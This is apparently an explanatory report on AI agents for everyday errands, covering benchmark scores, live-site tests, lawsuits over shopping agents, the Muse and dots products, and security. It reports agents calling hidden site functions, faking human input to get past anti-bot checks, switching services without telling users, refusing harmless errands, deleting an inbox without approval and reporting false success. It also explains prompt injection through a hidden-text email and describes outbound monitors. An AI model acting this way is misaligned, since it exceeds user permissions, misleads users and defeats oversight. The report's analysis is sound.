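GPT-5.5 got past this advertisement by reading the site's code and calling hidden functions that opened the checkout page, and it received full marks. It bypassed the visible interface in 27 of the 108 tasks, and Opus 4.7 did so in 45. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also received full marks on a programming project that it uploaded with a secret access key still inside. Users would therefore not always be happy with a completed task.

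### Complete and partial scores since June

Within months, TechRadar reported much higher scores on OSWorld 2.0, with GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%, Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% and GPT-5.6 at 65.7%. A reader who remembered the 20.6% from June could easily conclude that agents had nearly solved the test.

These are partial scores. Anthropic's release table for Claude Fable 5.1, which Tabbit reproduces, lists a partial score of 77.9% and a "strict", or complete, score of 41.7%. OpenAI's figures are less clearly labeled, but the 62.6% it reported for GPT-5.6 Sol is close to the partial score of 62.7% in *OSWorld 2.0*, a results page from Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark. That page gives the same model a complete score of 27.3%. The tracker Steel.dev also labels Astra's 72.6% as partial and gives no complete score.

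| System | Complete | Partial | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Tabbit, from Anthropic |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Sai (Simular) | 28.3% | 73.0% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | Steel.dev, from OpenAI |
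| Claude Opus 4.8 (best in June) | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues |

The best complete score in early December was therefore about 44%, more than twice the June figure. The true improvement may be smaller. XLANG Lab numbers its releases so that people compare only results from the same one, and the August release changed both the tasks and the grading. Anthropic made further changes for its Fable 5.1 run, and OpenAI tested Astra only on the tasks that run offline. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at the same effort setting, with scores 13 points apart, quite possibly because the release changed. If the lower score comes from the June tasks, the comparable rise is from 20.6% to 31.4%, which is still fast for half a year.

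Partial scores are also a poor guide to how many tasks an agent finishes. Sai has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3, but its complete score is 11 points lower. Someone who plans to finish the work themselves might prefer Sai, while the complete score is more useful to someone who wants to hand over the whole job.

Speed has improved too. OpenAI estimates from a simulation that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's estimated time is less than half the 1.6 hours a person needs for the median workflow.

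### What the short tasks predicted

The models that did better on the short tasks also did better on the long ones. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8, which beat GPT-5.5. Their partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 are in the same order, at 66.1%, 54.8% and 49.5%, with wider gaps. The basic skills also carried over, since few failures on the long tasks came from a model being unable to operate a program.

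The short tasks did not show how much of a longer job an agent would finish. Some of the drop is expected because errors add up. If an agent completes 83% of 30-call tasks and its chance of a fatal mistake stays the same at each call, it would complete about 16% of tasks ten times as long. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6%, which is close to this simple estimate.

But length explains only part of the result, because agents also failed most of the shorter workflows. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than about two and three quarter hours. These groups contain only 25 and 17 tasks, so the rates are rough. On 44% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, the average partial score across five models was below 30%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that METR's findings about task length in software work apply only partly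 to general computer use.

The original OSWorld left out much of what makes these workflows difficult. Its requests rarely depended on facts found only in an old form, the rules didn't change partway through, and the agent couldn't ask the user questions. Even short everyday errands often involve at least one of these complications. A ten-minute return can go wrong because the shop emails a new address after the agent has filled in the label.

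## Errands on live websites

OSWorld 2.0 uses imitation shops and banks, which lack the defenses many real companies use to keep software out. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested eight models on 153 errands across 144 live websites. The errands include ordering groceries, booking travel, applying for jobs, listing a car for sale and writing reviews.

### Real shops without real orders

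Each errand would normally change a company's records, for example by adding an order or a reservation. Zhang and colleagues couldn't let eight models place hundreds of real orders, so a person first completed each errand and identified the network request that makes it final. For a purchase, this is the message a browser sends when the customer clicks "Place Order". When an agent triggers this request, software connected to the browser saves a copy and blocks it. Everything the agent does before that point reaches the real site.

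This works only if a single request commits the user. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out some common errands, such as paid subscriptions and anything that requires a government ID.

The agent acts for a fictional customer named Alex Green and has a résumé, a working email account and a fake payment card. It has full permission to log in, buy and submit, and is instructed not to ask for confirmation. All eight models ran in the OpenClaw harness and had half an hour for each errand.

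Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judges each run by comparing the record of the agent's work, including any blocked request, with the person's version. The agent may take a different route, but it gets no credit unless it enters all the right details and tries to submit them.

| Model | Success rate | Median tool calls | Average cost per errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | $7.51 |
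| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | $0.11 |

All eight models failed the same 68 errands. Sonnet 4.6 completed 10 of 16 shopping errands, but only 2 of 13 travel errands and none of the 8 job-search errands. It typically took about ten minutes per errand, while a person needed about four and a half. These models are now several releases old, and newer ones would presumably do better.

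GPT-5.4's score is hard to interpret. It completed 75% of OSWorld's desktop tasks, so it can operate a computer. But on ClawBench it often gave up almost immediately, and in at least half of its runs the browser apparently never contacted a website. Zhang and colleagues report that some agents refused harmless errands on safety grounds, which may partly explain these failures.

The grading of GPT-5.4 is also doubtful. The automated judge passed it on 10 errands and a human reviewer passed it on 13, but they disagreed about 23, so they had no passes in common. For Sonnet 4.6, the human reviewer confirmed 47 of the judge's 51 passes, so the top score is much more trustworthy.

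### An order for a cleanser and a serum

One errand was to buy a cleanser and a serum from a Korean skincare collection at the shop Soko Glam. Sonnet 4.6 opened the collection and added a $21 cleansing balm to the bag, then a $25 serum. With both items in the bag, for a total of $46, it clicked "Check out". On the next page it filled in an email address, a first name and a last name. It had typed "664 Spadin" in the street address box when the run ended, less than three minutes after it began.

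ClawBench may have cut the agent off before it could finish this order. The agent stopped in the middle of a street name, after the checkout page had already sent the shop a draft of the order with an empty address. That draft set off ClawBench's check for the final request, and catching that request is one of the things that ends a run. Zhang and colleagues present the run as a failure to commit, in which the agent does everything right except submit the order, but an agent that was only hesitating to submit would be unlikely to stop partway through the address. They examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs and found seven that got nearly to the end without the final click.

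Other agents do seem to have stopped on their own. Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation page and went no further. Developers train agents to ask before placing an order, but ClawBench tells them not to ask. An agent that fills the cart and then waits has disobeyed its instructions in this test, though many shoppers would want it to wait.

### Faults of the agent and obstacles from the site

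The table shows what went wrong in the 26 failed runs. Some runs had more than one problem.

| Problem | Runs | Where the problem lies |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-bot wall | 8 | Site |
| Stopped before the final submission | 7 | Agent, or the test |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | Either |
| Wrong version of a product | 4 | Mostly agent |
| Endless repetition on a page that keeps changing | 3 | Mostly agent |
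| Invented details | 2 | Agent |

An anti-bot wall is a check meant to let people through and stop software, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle people solve to prove they are human. Zhang and colleagues met these walls on sites including Instacart, Indeed and the car rental site Sixt. Their agents were easy to tell from people because they never moved the mouse and left at most 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, while a person leaves about 250.

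If the 26 runs are typical and every errand that failed at an anti-bot wall would otherwise have succeeded, Sonnet 4.6's success rate would rise from 33% to about 54% without the walls. This is a generous estimate from a small sample. The walls therefore explain a large part of the low scores, but the agent would be unreliable even without them, because it would still fail nearly half of its errands.

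An agent is still responsible for what it does after a website blocks it. GLM-5 had to find and apply for a one-bedroom apartment in downtown Toronto for under $3,500 a month on the property site Zillow. Zillow required it to press and hold a button to show that it was human. The agent held the button for three seconds, which didn't work, and correctly concluded that the check was meant to stop software. It then tried to fake touch and mouse signals. When that failed too, it went to another rental site, viewit.ca, typed in a search and stopped without applying for anything.

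On other errands, agents replaced Uber Eats with DoorDash or SkipTheDishes without telling the user. The user might have credit with Uber Eats, or might not want another company to have their card number. When a site blocks an agent, the best response is probably to stop and tell the user. ClawBench gives no points for that, because an agent that can't solve a CAPTCHA fails the errand.

Other failures came from the models rather than a site's defenses, since other models completed the same task on the same site. Qwen 3.5, GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 all set up a meeting poll on the scheduling site Doodle, but GPT-5.4 got stuck on the grid of times, tried about a dozen workarounds in code and gave up. Gemini 3 Flash sent an invalid command and kept sending it until time ran out, adding the word "Inner" to it more than a hundred times.

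A few of the judge's verdicts are questionable. Sonnet 4.6 had to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets on DoorDash. It said the cart was correct but never submitted a valid order, so it deserved to fail. But the judge also marked the 20-piece box as wrong, apparently because the person had bought two boxes of ten, even though the request was for a 20-piece box.

In another case the judge was too lenient. Insurify, an American site that compares car insurance, rejected Alex Green's Toronto postcode, so Qwen 3.5 entered one from New York. The judge passed this attempt, even though the quotes would be no use to a driver in Toronto.

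### Errands that end in an answer

In many everyday requests, the user wants the agent to find something out and write it up, rather than buy something or fill in a form. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 77 tasks, such as finding a bag under $75 for a full day's backpacking, recommending studio apartments or comparing a sneaker's price at several shops.

They published results in November for 23 configurations, each a model in a particular harness, usually with a setting for how much the model reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the best result, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each passed 38. The harness made a large difference, with GPT-5.6 Luna passing 32% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex but only 13% in Qwen Code.

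There is no answer key, because many different bags or apartments could be right. Instead, at least three people agree in advance on what a good answer to each task must contain. For the studio apartments, grading works like this:

1. A program recalculates the monthly cost and the cash needed to move in, and compares both with the user's limits.
2. A language model opens the pages that the agent cited and checks whether they show the rent and the date the apartment becomes available.
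3. The model uses these findings to score each part of the answer from 1 to 5, following written descriptions of what deserves a 1, a 3 or a 5.

An answer passes if its weighted average is at least 85% of the maximum and no part scores below 3. With four equally important parts, scores of 5, 4, 4 and 4 just pass, while four 4s fail. The pass rate depends heavily on this threshold. Opus 5.5 would pass 86% of the tasks at a threshold of 75% and 12% at 95%. The ranking changes little between thresholds of 75% and 90%, so it is more informative than the figure of 54.55%.

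### Claims that go beyond their sources

Huang and colleagues looked at why four of the strongest configurations lost points. The most common fault was a claim that the cited page didn't fully support. For example, a bookstore asked for ways to grow its newsletter, with sources. Opus 5.5 suggested rewarding readers who refer their friends, with prizes ranging from a public mention to store credit. The page it cited supported only the public mention. Store credit may be a good idea, but the bookstore would wrongly believe that the idea came from the source.

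This fault appeared in 9.1 of every 100 graded parts of the strong agents' answers, compared with 5.4 for a group of cheaper agents. The cheaper agents may not have been more careful with their sources, though. Each lost score gets only one explanation, so an exaggerated claim can go uncounted when the same part of the answer also has a missing file or a wrong figure. The checking model also makes mistakes. When Huang and colleagues altered claims or citations on purpose, it caught 91% of the faults but also flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims.

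Exaggerated claims were the most common fault, with 120 cases, and usually lost the agent one point. In 119 other cases, the agent found something the user needed to know but didn't report it properly. For instance, GPT-6.1 Sol gave official wage figures for software developers but didn't mention that they also include software testers, which it had noticed during its research.

A less common fault can be much more expensive for the user. One user planned to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out to tourists, and asked for a quick check of the market. The city restricts short-term rentals of whole homes unless the owner lives there. GPT-6 Sol mentioned only that the property would have to be legally eligible and never looked up the local rules. Even if every figure in such an answer matched its source, the user could still buy a cabin that they can't legally rent out.

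Correct answers go out of date. Huang and colleagues regraded one set of answers as the cited pages changed, and the average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4% in 30 days. This drop is reasonable to measure because a recommendation is less useful once the price has risen or the apartment has gone. Comparing two agents therefore requires grading their answers at about the same time.

### Why the two tests can't be compared

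The scores of 33.3% in April and 54.55% in November don't show that agents improved by 21 points, because no model took both tests and the tests require different things. A ClawBench agent has to fill out a company's forms and try to submit something. An EverydayBench agent produces a report, a table or a file, and often doesn't need to operate a website. On a sample of 25 EverydayBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32% whether it could use a browser or only search.

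The researchers also treat interrupted runs differently. Huang and colleagues repeat a task after a crash or a timeout until the agent finishes it. On ClawBench, an agent fails if it runs out of time before completing the errand, which happened in almost half of GLM-5's runs.

The passing standards have little in common either. ClawBench doesn't assess whether a purchase was wise, while an agent can fail EverydayBench because its advice is too general. An agent could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on the other, for example if it can write an excellent comparison of strollers but can't buy one. Measuring progress since April would require running the newer models on ClawBench itself, ideally on the same days as the old ones, because the sites keep changing.

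### A shop rebuilt for agents

Agents might also do better because websites become easier for them to use. In July, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) tested this in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, using two versions of a prototype online shop with the same products, prices, stock and checkout. In the ordinary version, the product data sat inside the code that draws the page. The agent-ready version also supplied the data in separate files in a standard format. Its buttons had hidden labels that named the product and showed whether it was in stock, and some information came with dates and supporting evidence.

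Three models attempted five tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 300 runs. Two people graded the results. The agents fully succeeded in 74 of 150 runs (49.3%) on the ordinary version and in 134 of 150 (89.3%) on the agent-ready one. They also needed fewer steps on the agent-ready version, averaging 6.5 instead of 9.3.

| Model | Ordinary shop | Agent-ready shop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 86% |
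| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 88% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 64% | 94% |

In this experiment, changing the site helped more than changing the model, since the weakest model on the new version of the site beat the strongest model on the old one.

The 300 runs covered only one shop and five tasks, so the sample is much smaller than it sounds. About three quarters of the improvement came from two of those tasks, extracting product details and comparing products. The gains on choosing a product that met several conditions and on looking up a store policy were small enough to be due to chance. The new version also had clearer product information, which would help human shoppers too. Some of the gain may come from that, but Elnaffar and Rashidi did not test the changes one at a time.

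All three models were also old by July 2026. A newer model might find the product data in the ordinary version without help, which would make the redesign matter much less. Nobody has tested this, so the 40-point gain is a poor estimate of how much today's agents would benefit from better websites.

When a page is confusing by accident, either a better model or a change to the site can solve the problem. A better model can work out what an unlabeled button does, or the shop can label it. Better models are less of a substitute for the site's cooperation when a company wants to keep agents out. A more capable agent may get past some barriers, but the company can add stronger ones or go to court.

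### Amazon's walls and lawsuits

Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser, Comet, includes a shopping agent called the Assistant that can buy things through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the Assistant did not identify itself as software and broke the site's terms. The law firm Cooley summarizes the case in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's site, ruling that it needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. A court suspended the order during the appeal, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

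On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges therefore found that the customer was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, with the agent's help.

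They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the anti-hacking laws, so Perplexity has not won the case yet. Cooley stresses that the ruling left other claims open, such as breach of contract. The judges also said the result could differ for an agent that has more autonomy or communicates more directly with a site's servers. An agent that runs in a browser on its maker's computers might therefore have a weaker defense.

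The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to allow agents on its site. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse's users saw a pop-up saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon also filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity, accusing the company of misleading the appeals court. This accusation could matter a good deal if it concerns how the Assistant works, because the ruling depended on that.

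Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personal recommendations on its pages, which suggests a commercial motive as well as a concern for security. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon has much more to lose if people stop looking at its pages than a small shop with few regular visitors, which may welcome any agent that brings an order.

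Websites traditionally turn software away with a file called robots.txt, which tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. This doesn't work well here because the file lists visitors by name. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Muse gave Amazon no name to list, so Amazon had only its terms of use to rely on. If agents identified themselves, a shop could admit some and refuse others. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that agents need to interact with websites more as people do. That might get them past some blocks, but it would also make them harder for a shop to detect.

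The terms of use bind the customer, who agreed to them when opening the account. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the customer is also the one who accesses the site. A customer who sends an agent to Amazon may therefore be the one who breaks the contract, even though the agent's maker decided how it browses and whether it identifies itself.

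## Personal agents on sale in 2026

Two large technology companies launched personal agents in September 2026. Meta released Muse, the assistant that Amazon blocked, in the United States on 8 September, and OpenAI released dots three weeks later. Either could attempt the burrito order from *AI 2027*. Both keep working after the user closes the app, and sometimes suggest errands the user didn't ask for.

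### What the two agents do

Muse looks like a text thread. Users write to it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and can give it a name and an avatar, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with its own browser. The example tasks in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) include booking travel, getting a bill lowered, and turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

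Much of what Meta's Muse agent can do depends on which accounts the user connects. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* lists Gmail, Spotify, Ticketmaster, Shopify and OpenTable. It also lists Instagram and Facebook, from which Muse draws information about the user. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* adds health and smart-home apps, and describes Muse as modeled on OpenClaw. Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any.

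Muse is free for most purposes. Meta also offers a $100 plan, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, expects that most people won't need to pay, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*.

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything." Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and works with the apps its user has connected to ChatGPT. In one example from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks whether the shop matches lower prices and starts a refund request once the user approves.

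At first, using dots on a personal account required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Sam Altman said this was because dots use a lot of computing power and OpenAI wanted to learn from a small group first (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). On 2 December, OpenAI added dots to the Plus plan, which costs $20 a month (Engadget, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). American Plus subscribers also got the wallet that had been limited to Pro.

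Both agents ask before spending money. Muse also asks before sending an email and keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do. Users can pause a dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

OpenAI says that when ChatGPT asks permission to act in a connected app, the user can sometimes allow all later low-risk actions on that account, or stop the requests for supported actions altogether. Either choice spares the user requests that can become tiresome, but also leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake.

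### What early reviewers found

In *OpenAI’s Dots*, Voorhees describes setting up a dot in launch week, naming it Puck and using it more and more. At first, Puck could access only its own computer, and it asked for each further permission when a task required it, which Voorhees thought OpenAI had done really well. He complained mostly about the software around the model. A user could have only one dot, the dot could connect to only one Mac at a time, and the user couldn't search its single, ever longer conversation.

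*How I'm Using AI Agents* (Caplan, 2026) names dots as one of three early favorites among the twelve agents, including Muse, that Caplan was testing in October. Caplan's dot found an appointment that was in a buried email but missing from the calendar. It also collected related emails into a document, a task that would otherwise have taken 45 minutes. For shopping and reservations, Caplan praised a different agent, Hark, which worked out a tricky itinerary and booked it on Amtrak's clumsy website.

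These are first impressions from reviewers who enjoy trying new software, and neither counted how often the agents failed. But their experiences are fairly consistent. They praised Dots mainly for its work with email, calendars and documents, and Caplan thinks early agents help most with the inbox. Hardly any of this work involves ordering from a company.

### Four rides in a week

The companies that would receive such orders have seen very few. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*, collected figures that three of them gave investors in late October and early November:

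- **Uber:** In the week of Halloween, outside agents booked four rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries, out of 320 million rides and deliveries in total.
- **DoorDash:** Agents had produced "maybe several hundred orders in total" since they became available.
- **Airbnb:** Out of nearly half a million bookings a day, Muse and Instinct accounted for "a very non-material number".

Uber's figure is about one order in 635,000. Airbnb's is much less informative, because an executive might call even 1% of its bookings immaterial, and that would be nearly 5,000 a day.

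The true numbers could be higher, because a company can count only the agents it recognizes. An agent that works in a browser with the customer's own login may look like the customer, and Amazon has complained that Muse does not identify itself. But even if Uber had missed 99 of every 100 agent orders, agents would have placed only about one order in 6,300.

By Halloween, Muse had been on sale for less than eight weeks and only in the United States, while dots were a month old and required a $100 subscription for personal use. Uber's worldwide total therefore includes many customers who could not have used either agent. A better measure would be the share of Muse and dots users who ordered a ride with them, but neither Uber nor DoorDash can calculate that from its own orders.

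The figures also leave out most of what Voorhees and Caplan liked. When an agent sorts an inbox, finds a missed appointment or calls an electric company, Uber has no order to count. If an agent compares ten restaurants and its user then opens DoorDash and orders from one of them, the order looks to DoorDash like any other customer's.

The figures also don't cover the companies' own AI. Uber Eats customers can upload a photo of a handwritten shopping list and have software fill the basket. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, said these baskets are about twice the average size, although people with a written list were probably planning a big shop anyway. All three companies would rather have customers use their own AI tools than an outsider's, which gives them a motive to play down Muse and dots. Still, executives who mislead investors about such numbers risk legal trouble, and the figures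 are too low to be explained by slight understatement.

Mark Zuckerberg has predicted that billions of people will have a personal agent within five years. Meta could make this prediction come true by giving every WhatsApp user access to Muse, even if they rarely asked it to do anything.

### Three explanations

Khosrowshahi's explanation is that ordering is already easy. Customers take a median of 50 seconds to order an Uber and 90 seconds to order from Uber Eats, so an agent can save them little time. This is convincing for rides. But agents placed 125 times as many food orders as ride bookings, and 40 extra seconds seem unlikely to account for all of that difference. Food orders may suit agents for another reason, perhaps because people can plan them hours ahead. The explanation also fails for Airbnb, since choosing a holiday home can take several evenings.

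Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, says that 80% of travelers like researching their trips, and that they want to look at photos and decide together with their companions. He may well be right, but that explains only why people don't delegate the choice. Typing in passport numbers, like ordering an Uber, is probably something few people enjoy, and an agent could do it after the family has picked a house.

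People may also resist having a choice made for them, whether or not they enjoy choosing. The Laconia Daily Sun reports an experiment in which participants booking travel who learned that their choices were predictable deliberately picked trips that fitted their stated preferences less well. Enjoyment can't explain that, because a worse trip is no more fun to choose. The experiment suggests that an agent that offers three houses will meet less resistance than one that says it has found the perfect house.

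The last explanation is distrust. PYMNTS's *Consumers Want AI to Shop With Them, Not for Them* (2026) describes a May survey in which consumers welcomed AI for finding and comparing products but wanted more human control over payments and irreversible decisions. Some people who sell agents share this caution. Andrew Lee, founder of the agent company Tasklet, told CBS News that agents are fully capable of shopping, but that his company does not yet recommend them for it because they are "fundamentally hard to trust."

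Distrust fits the pattern better than the other two explanations, since reviewers used dots for reading and organizing and the missing orders all involve payment. But distrust doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Muse and dots already ask for approval before they pay, so someone who distrusts the agent can read the order first. Reading it takes time, though, and a 50-second task leaves almost no time for that. TidBITS's *Why AI Agents Fill Me with Dread* makes both complaints: clicking "unsubscribe" in a newsletter takes minimal effort, and the kind of trust the author has in a family member took decades to build.

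A simpler explanation is that few people had these agents in October. Dots now come with a $20 plan that many people already pay for, so if price and availability were the main obstacles, orders from agents should rise sharply by the time Uber and DoorDash report their next results. If orders stay in the hundreds, this explanation will look weak.

### When delegation saves time

All of this can go into one comparison. Delegating an errand makes sense if:

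> time to do it yourself > time to instruct and check the agent + (chance of failure × cost of a failure)

The cost of a failure includes the time needed to repair the damage and do the errand after all. Rearranging gives the lowest success rate at which the agent is worth using:

> required success rate = 1 − (time to do it yourself − time to instruct and check) ÷ cost of a failure

Suppose ordering a ride yourself takes 50 seconds, while telling an agent where you want to go and checking the ride it proposes takes 35. The agent saves you 15 seconds. If a car sent to the wrong address delays you by 10 minutes, the agent has to succeed 97.5% of the time to break even. If instructing and checking take 50 seconds or more, even a perfect agent saves no time.

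Megan Roszak, the executive coach who got $250 back on returns, also had her agent book an appointment with her electric company. She told CBS News that it saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes. Suppose such a chore takes 40 minutes without an agent, instructing and checking the agent takes 5, and a failure takes an hour to put right. The agent then saves time on average if it succeeds more than about 42% of the time.

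| Errand | Doing it yourself | Instructing and checking | Cost of a failure | Required success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber ride | 50 seconds | 35 seconds | 10 minutes | 97.5% |
| Uber Eats order | 90 seconds | 35 seconds | 10 minutes | 91% |
| Phone chore | 40 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 42% |
| Phone chore, failure noticed too late | 40 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 hours | 88% |

The two Uber times and the 40 minutes come from real users. The other figures are assumptions, but the gap between the first and third rows is so wide that moderate changes to them would not close it. Roszak's agent, Fo, and the best model on ShellBench each completed between 60% and 75% of their test tasks. An agent of roughly that quality would be worth using for the phone chore but would waste time on the ride. So Roszak's enthusiasm is consistent with Uber's four bookings.

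In the last row, the agent fails but reports success. It says a technician will come on Tuesday, but no appointment exists, and the user waits at home for half the day. The agent is as reliable as in the row above, but it has to be right twice as often to be worth using. If the electric company sent confirmation emails, the user would lose less time, because they could notice the same day that none had arrived.

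The rule counts time spent on an errand only if the user would rather be doing something else, so a couple who enjoy looking at holiday homes gain nothing from an agent that does it for them. For an errand the user would otherwise skip, even an unreliable agent can be worth using. Roszak used to let returns go, so without the agent she would have lost the money. If her time is worth $60 an hour, instructing the agent takes 5 minutes, and a failure wastes an hour, even a 21% chance of getting $250 back would be worth taking.

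Subscriptions add a fixed monthly cost. At a 70% success rate, an agent saves an average of 17 minutes on the 40-minute chore, which is worth $8.50 to someone who values an hour at $30. That person would need three such chores a month to justify $20 for Plus, or twelve to justify $100 for Pro. This calculation slightly undervalues both plans, because they include the rest of ChatGPT. It also suggests why Caplan, who uses dots several times a day for work, gets more out of them than someone who makes an occasional return.

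Averages are less useful when a rare failure is disastrous. If one failure in a hundred wastes 100 hours instead of one, the required success rate for the phone chore rises from 42% to 71%. Hardly anyone could estimate such a risk in advance, since an agent might work well for months before a disastrous failure. Limiting what the agent can damage is more practical.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described a failure of this kind on X in February 2026. Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an email inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until told to. The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue could not stop it by sending instructions from a phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

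According to Yue, the agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. The real inbox was much larger, and its text exceeded what the model could take in at once. When this happens, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary left out the instruction to wait for approval, so the model carried on without it.

The instruction could disappear because it existed only as text in the model's input. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 similarly forgot rules during long office workflows. The test inbox could not reveal this problem because it was too small to trigger compaction. Nobody attacked the agent, the instruction was clear, and the user understood AI risks far better than most customers do.

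Permissions enforced outside the model are safer than instructions given to it. If the mail account had allowed the agent to read and label messages but not delete them, losing the instruction would have done no harm. Muse's separate settings for reading and sending email work on this principle. So does a wallet that requires the user's fingerprint before it pays, whether or not the model requests approval.

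Approval also has to come early enough. xAI warns in *Use Grok Bot*, its guide to a rival agent, that an approval "does not reverse work already completed." A user who refuses the fiftieth deletion still has to recover the first 49. Most email services keep deleted messages in a trash folder for a while, but a message that an agent has sent to the wrong person can't be taken back.

### Instructions from strangers

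The same access becomes more dangerous when someone tries to misuse it. Suppose an agent is handling a return and opens an email that appears to come from the seller. Below the return address, in white text on a white background, the email says that refunds over $100 require the customer's latest bank statement, and gives an address to send it to. The user would see nothing unusual, but the agent reads the hidden text and may treat it as a step in the return.

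This is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request, the harness's rules and the seller's email as one sequence of text. The harness can label which part came from whom, and developers train models to follow the user's part and treat the rest as information. This training makes a model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but it doesn't eliminate the risk. Ordinary software, by contrast, can store the words "delete everything" in a customer's address field with no risk of carrying them out.

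Such text is hard to filter out because useful emails also contain instructions. An agent that ignored every instruction from a seller would not send the jacket to the right warehouse. The agent has to work out which instructions serve the user's purpose, and a competent attacker will write instructions that seem to serve it.

Willison has pointed out that the worst thefts require three things: private data, text from strangers, and a way to send information out. A personal agent with an email account has all three. Removing any one would prevent the theft of the bank statement, but the agent needs each of them for its work. For example, it has to read messages from strangers to manage an inbox, and it has to send messages to ask for a refund.

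Developers therefore add a second check. Muse shares its virtual machine with another agent, the Sentinel, which has to approve everything that Muse sends to the internet. Dots have their own check. Grok Bot's check considers what the user asked for in their own messages, and does not count text from an email or web page as a request. In the example above, the user asked for a refund and the agent is about to send a bank statement to a stranger, which the check should easily recognize as wrong. It would be less likely to catch an email that only changed the return address, because the user did want to post the jacket somewhere.

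According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), dots have been able to sign in to websites since December, and the model never sees the password when they use the password manager 1Password. As with Muse, an attacker therefore can't trick the agent into revealing it. But a dot stays signed in until the session expires, and during that time an injected instruction could misuse the account without the password.

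OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk for dots but do not remove it. The company gave a similar warning about dots' predecessor, ChatGPT agent, saying that its safeguards "don’t eliminate all risks". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that about 1% of attacks still succeeded in its test of the model in a browser, and it called this a meaningful risk. Models have changed a lot since then, so the figure is a poor estimate for the agents now on sale.

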